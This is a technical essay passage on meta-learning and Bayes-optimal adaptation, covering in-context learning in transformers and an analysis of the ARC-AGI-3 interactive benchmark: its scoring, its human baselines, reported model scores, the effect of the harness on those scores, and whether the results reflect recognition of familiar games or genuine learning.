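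Some changes to a task are easier to handle. Kuo and colleagues trained networks on the moving-tiger problem with clues that were right 70 percent of the time, then tested them with clues that were right 80 percent of the time. The network with prediction training scored −15.9 on average, close to optimal, and the one trained only on reward scored −25.6. An exact Bayesian learner from the old task would multiply its odds by 7/3 for each clue, when the correct factor is now 4, so it would update too cautiously but in the right direction. The alternating device, by contrast, requires information that a counter has already discarded.

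*Bayesian Meta-Learning with Expert Feedback for Task-Shift Adaptation through Causal Embeddings* (Mäkinen, Loría and Kaski, 2026) observes that meta-learning methods do well on new tasks from the training distribution but often fail on tasks outside it. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives error bounds with a term that is zero when training and test environments have the same distribution and grows as the two distributions diverge. For these networks, the training mixture determines both the environment class and the prior.

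### Planning before the episode begins

An agent can weigh immediate payouts against information without planning during an episode. One can find the Bayes-optimal policy for a gambling machine by looking ahead through every possible sequence of pulls and payouts, updating the counts along each branch. This calculation can be done once, before the first episode, and the results stored.

A gambler choosing between two arms over 20 pulls can face more than 360 billion histories, but only 8,855 combinations of successes and failures on the two arms. A system with four counters and a table of the best action for each combination is therefore Bayes-optimal in every situation that can arise. It adapts, and its memory summarizes the evidence exactly, but it doesn't predict outcomes or compare plans while it operates.

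The Bayesian gambler that Mikulik and colleagues used as a benchmark works in much the same way. It uses *Gittins indices*, which combine an arm's expected payout and the value of learning more about it into one number that depends only on that arm's own successes and failures. Mikulik and colleagues computed the indices in advance, so their gambler only had to look up two numbers and pull the arm with the higher one. Their networks matched its rewards after trial-and-error training that makes actions more likely when they lead to higher returns, so the training didn't have to compare plans either.

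Limiting the system's size doesn't necessarily mean it must contain a planner. With ten arms and 100 pulls, a table covering every combination of counts would need more than 10²² rows. But if the arms are independent and the run is endless with geometric discounting, choosing the arm with the highest Gittins index is optimal. When the arms also share the same prior, 5,050 indices cover the first 100 pulls. This shortcut works because pulling one arm reveals nothing about the others and doesn't change them.

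Many other tasks have no known shortcut, and Kuo and colleagues point out that computing a Bayes-optimal policy is intractable for all but the simplest problems with hidden states. A compact system that did well on such tasks might have to work out the consequences of its actions while it runs. The two-way simulation test could not detect whether a system does this, because it compares two systems' memory states and outputs without examining how each system computes its outputs from its memory states.

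## Adaptation in context by networks with frozen weights

In the coin experiments, nearly every training episode used a coin with a new bias, so the networks couldn't succeed by memorizing particular coins. If training instead draws on a fixed list of tasks, a network can adapt in two ways. In *task recognition*, it uses evidence from an episode to identify which training task it faces. In *new learning*, it uses the evidence to estimate something that was not on the list. Either is enough for adaptive competence on the training tasks, and the difference appears only when the network is given a new task.

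The networks in this section are mostly *transformers*, the kind used in current language models. A transformer produces each output from the sequence it receives as input, called its *context*, so its memory of an episode is whatever the context contains. A recurrent network instead carries a compressed state from step to step.

### A list of slopes

Suppose the task is to predict y = wx + noise, where the slope w is hidden and the noise has variance 0.25. Training uses only two slopes, −1 and 1, equally often. The best predictor for this training works out how probable each listed slope is and averages them:

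ŵ = Σ wᵢ P(wᵢ | examples).

After one example with x = 1 and y = 1, the predictor's estimate is 0.999. But if the true slope is 0.4, the estimate after sixteen examples with x = 1 and an average y of 0.4 is 1.000, because 0.4 is closer to 1 than to −1. Further evidence makes the predictor more certain of the wrong slope.

*Ridge regression* instead chooses the w that minimizes Σ(y − wx)² + 0.25w². This is the Bayesian estimate if slopes come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, which covers every possible slope. It does worse on the familiar task, where one example gives an estimate of 0.8, but better on the new one, where sixteen examples give 0.394.

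Raventós and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested which of these a transformer learns. Their tasks had several inputs, each with its own hidden weight. They varied the number of different training tasks but always trained on 128 million sequences. With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer's errors on the training tasks closely matched those of the list-based predictor, and it couldn't solve new tasks. With enough tasks, it could solve new ones and behaved much like ridge regression. In smaller transformers, this change happened at about 2,900 tasks. Above that number, their learning curves resembled those of a model trained on unlimited tasks.

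The transformer that can solve new tasks is not Bayes-optimal for its own training tasks. Those tasks form a finite set, and however large the set is, the best predictor for it is one that recognizes which of them it has been given. Too little training doesn't seem to explain why the transformer differs from this predictor, since Raventós and colleagues found similar learning curves when they trained for four times as many steps. A premise of Bayes-optimality on a finite set of training tasks would therefore select the predictor that recognizes those tasks and exclude the more adaptable network. Performance on tasks held out of training is a better premise.

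But the new tasks are still linear, and ridge regression's prior covers only linear relationships. If y depended on the square of x, ridge regression would fit the best straight line, much as the list-based predictor picks the nearest slope. The experiment shows that varied training can widen a network's prior well beyond its training tasks, but not that the network can learn a relationship outside that wider prior.

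### Imitating a learner or predicting the best action

Regression involves no actions. Laskin and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained transformers to act by having them imitate another system's learning:

1. Run an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm on many separate tasks, and record everything it observes, does and receives as it improves.
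2. Train a transformer to predict each action from the recorded history before it, which spans many episodes.
3. Freeze the weights and let the transformer act on a task, adding its own actions and their results to the context.

In recordings of a learning algorithm, later actions are better than earlier ones, and a network can predict them accurately only if it reproduces the improvement. Recordings of experts would not work as well, because an expert's first episode is as good as its last. Laskin and colleagues found that transformers trained on recordings of a learning algorithm improved entirely in context and needed less experience than the algorithm they had imitated.

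Imitation also copies the source's weaknesses. A transformer that perfectly reproduced the crude learner on the two-armed gambling machine would sometimes commit to the wrong arm.

A second method trains the network to predict the best action directly. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to predict the optimal action in a current state, given a set of past interactions from the same task. They called the result a *decision-pretrained transformer*. The method requires knowing the optimal action in every training task.

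This network explores although nobody trained it to. Suppose the pulls so far imply a 0.7 probability that the left arm is better. The network minimizes its expected log loss by predicting "left" with probability 0.7. If it draws its action from that prediction, it goes left 70 percent of the time, as Thompson sampling would. On the 0.7 and 0.3 machine, a perfect network of this kind would lose about 1.7 points over an endless run, compared with an average of 1.25 for the tally rule. It loses more because it sometimes pulls the arm it rates as worse.

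*Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) generalizes the second method by letting one algorithm collect the experience and another supply the actions to imitate. The algorithm that supplies the actions may have information the network lacks, such as the identity of the task. In that case, the network can at best average that algorithm's choices over all the tasks consistent with its context.

Lee and colleagues report that their transformers also handled tasks from outside the training distribution, so recognizing individual training tasks can't be the whole explanation. But neither method requires the network to predict the results of its actions. The training targets are actions, and in the second method any planning took place before training, when someone worked out the optimal actions. Neither method therefore guarantees that a network will form a model of its environment.

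### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a scorable benchmark that comes close to the adaptive premise. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded, describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A player sees a grid of 64 × 64 colored cells and can use up to five keys, an undo action and a click on any cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or how to win. Each game has several levels, which combine its mechanics in increasingly difficult ways.

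This premise is more demanding than most of the earlier ones because it requires discovering the goal. A policy in ForkWorld received its destination as an input, whereas here the prompt specifies only that the player's goal is to win.

The designers tried to prevent success without learning. They avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and they treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The 110 private games are harder and use a wider range of mechanics.

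The score depends on how many actions a player needs on first contact with a game. If a level takes a typical person h actions and the system a actions, the level score is

(h/a)², up to a maximum of 115 percent.

The formula printed in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper also squares the cap, which would allow 132 percent, but the text gives 115. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the person earns 25 percent. Evaluators stop a run once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so a success at that limit earns only 4 percent. Later levels have more weight, so finishing only the first three levels of a five-level game at human efficiency earns (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40 percent.

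The person here is also new to the game and has to explore, unlike the informed benchmark policy in ForkWorld. Mistakes are recoverable because a player can restart the current level at any time, although *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes that a restart counts as an action.

A typical tester does not score 100 percent under either of the two definitions of the human baseline, despite the claim that humans solve 100 percent of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it if at least two of them finished every level. For each level, the baseline h is the median among the players who completed it, or the slower of the middle two if their number is even. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a stricter baseline at launch, the second-best player of the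 ten. OpenAI estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average tester would have scored 48 percent on the public games.

### Why efficiency matters

The 2025 preview competition barely penalized extra actions, because it ranked systems by the number of levels they completed and counted actions only to break ties. According to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), a system could take up to 96,000 steps in each of the three hidden games. The winner, StochasticGoose, used a network to predict which actions would change the picture, and tried those. The runner-up built a map of the screens it had seen and the actions that connected them. ARC Prize concluded that random search could solve some of the preview games without any reasoning.

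Under the current rule, a system that searches on that scale scores almost nothing. If a person needs 50 actions for a level and a system needs 96,000, the system gets less than a millionth of the full score, and evaluators would stop it after 250 actions anyway. The rule sets the kind of limit that a premise needs to exclude Flint's slow robot factory.

The limit applies only to actions in the game, so a system can reason for any length of time between moves, or simulate a million possible continuations, without lowering its score. An efficient system therefore can't be experimenting at random in the game, but it may still be doing a great deal of trial and error internally.

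### From half a percent to near saturation

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives the best score at release as 0.50 percent, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for two newer models, 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8 percent, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.16 percent for Opus 5 on July 24. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent under one test setup and 99.9 percent under another. All these scores are from the semi-private set, whose games are unpublished but are shown to outside models during testing.

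At its highest reasoning effort and under the second arrangement, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of the levels, and about half as many on average. Once a frontier model has worked out a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems learned to finish the games.

### One network, two policies

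The two arrangements differ in their *harness*, the program that passes observations to the model and returns its actions to the game. The Standard harness lets the model select notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next. When the conversation becomes too long, this harness condenses the older part, a process called *compaction*.

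OpenAI had already found how much this matters. In the official harness at the time, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every action. It could still see its past moves and short notes, but not the thinking behind them, and the oldest messages disappeared once the context exceeded 175,000 characters. With reasoning retained and compaction turned on, OpenAI reports that the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI has an obvious interest in such a result, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra found an even larger difference:

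| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scores 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. It also warns against comparing the 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, as many reports did, because the two scores come from different harnesses.

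The first two rows show, unexpectedly, that a little private reasoning is worse than none in the Standard harness. A model without private reasoning may do more of its thinking in its visible reply, where the harness can preserve it. If so, low effort shifts the useful thinking into private reasoning, which is lost after each move.

A formula makes it easier to say what the harness changes. Let h be the history of the game, c(h) the context that the harness builds from it, and f the network with its frozen weights. The policy is then

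π(h) = f(c(h)).

Changing c changes the policy even though every weight in f stays the same. If c turns two histories into the same context, the network must respond to both identically, however capable it is. The theorems about memory therefore apply to the network and harness together. A high score shows that together they retain the necessary distinctions, but these may be stored outside the network, for example in a text file.

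GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 percent on the easier public games with both retained reasoning and compaction, while Astra scored 99.9 percent on harder games with both. These harness features alone therefore don't explain Astra's competence. Preserving information helps only if the network produces something worth preserving and can use it later.

It also matters whether a harness contains knowledge about the games. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that Opus 4.6 rose from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one public game with a harness developed at Duke University, but stayed at 0 percent on another game. Such a harness can include strategies that a person discovered, in which case it partly serves as a domain index. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rejects harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use. This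 distinction seems right for the adaptive premise, since general-purpose memory gives a policy no information about which game it faces.

So the adaptive competence behind the 99.9 percent score belongs to Astra together with its context management. The 62.7 percent score also belongs to a combination, in which the model has to write down everything it will need later in its notes.

### Has the system seen this kind of game before?

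Recognition is easiest to demonstrate on the public games. The ARC Prize Foundation released a lookup-table program that scores 100 percent on all of them by replaying recordings of human players. The official leaderboard therefore excludes public scores.

Keeping the games private rules out such a table, but a model can still be familiar with the genre, because developers can generate a huge number of similar games and train it on the successful attempts. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper suggests that something like this happened, intentionally or not, with the two earlier benchmarks in the series. When Google's Gemini 3 worked on puzzles from those benchmarks, its reasoning used the standard code for the colors, in which 3 means green, although the code wasn't in the prompt.

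ARC-AGI-3 was public while developers were preparing the later models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares Opus 5's result on it with the model's score on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less on Witness. It stated the hidden rules of one puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on another that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on the genre, though it can't show what data Anthropic used.

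A system that states the rules before its first move is relying almost entirely on recognition, because it has not yet seen what any action does. Failing when familiar rules combine in an unfamiliar way is like the list-based predictor's failure on a slope of 0.4. This evidence covers only two puzzles and one model, and Witness doesn't show how much of Astra's later success is also due to recognition.

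A game can also be new when all its parts are familiar. Designers who choose 4 mechanics from a stock of 30 can make 27,405 combinations. A system that saw every mechanic in training may recognize all four in a new combination and still have to find out how they interact. People do this too, since they already know about objects, walls and gravity. As in the regression experiment, what matters is how far the system's prior extends beyond its training tasks.

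The efficiency score can't distinguish a good prior from good learning, because both reduce the number of actions. For a player who starts without knowing the rules, exploration accounts for much of the difference between a first attempt and the shortest solution. A system that comes close to the shortest solution on its first attempt may have learned from very few observations, or it may already have known most of what it needed.

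Difficulty with visual and spatial reasoning, and not only with learning, seems to have contributed to the early gap between people and AI systems on ARC-AGI-3. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five text games that imitate the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games without the grids. On the text games, people no longer needed fewer steps than AI systems. The imitation was rough, because some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial.

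### Models and plans in the notes

Astra's notes are unusually direct evidence of how a system plays. According to ARC Prize, Astra developed a compact notation during the games to record objects, rules, coordinates and unfinished plans. In one game, Astra noted which point on the screen operated each mechanism, then listed a series of changes to the mechanisms' lengths in order.

The separation was clearer when Astra could write and run programs, in a harness called PRO-LONG. For a maze with guards, it wrote a route finder, added rules for combat, and then modelled the guards' patrols. Another program compared predictions with what happened in the game. Together these programs resemble the world model and planner that Wentworth and Altair describe.

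The programs are outside the network, however, and Astra wrote them in a setup that makes writing them easy. They show that the network can build a model and a planner when it has somewhere to put them, but not that it contains the same parts when it plays without tools. Written plans don't prove planning either, because a system could choose its moves in some other way and write down a plan that fits. A better test would be to alter a note and check whether the next moves change accordingly.

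A high score does not require these structures either. Suppose developers generated millions of similar games, solved them with full knowledge of their rules, and trained a decision-pretrained transformer on the solutions. Given enough variety, the transformer might explore efficiently, infer the rules of a private game well enough to choose good moves, and match Astra's score. It would need to retain evidence about the game, but it could choose each action directly from that evidence without simulating outcomes. Whether a network of feasible size could do this for games as varied as these is an open question. Computing consequences during play would be more useful on levels that require longer sequences of moves.

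Two changes to the games would narrow the possible explanations. The first is to alter one of a game's mechanics while keeping its appearance. A system that relies on recognition would keep applying the old rule, while a learner would correct itself after a few actions. The decision-pretrained transformer might also pass this test if its training included such changes. The second is to ask the system, halfway through a level, to reach a position that doesn't help it win. A network trained only to predict winning moves would not have needed to learn how to do this, but a system with a model of the game and a general planner could apply both to the new goal.
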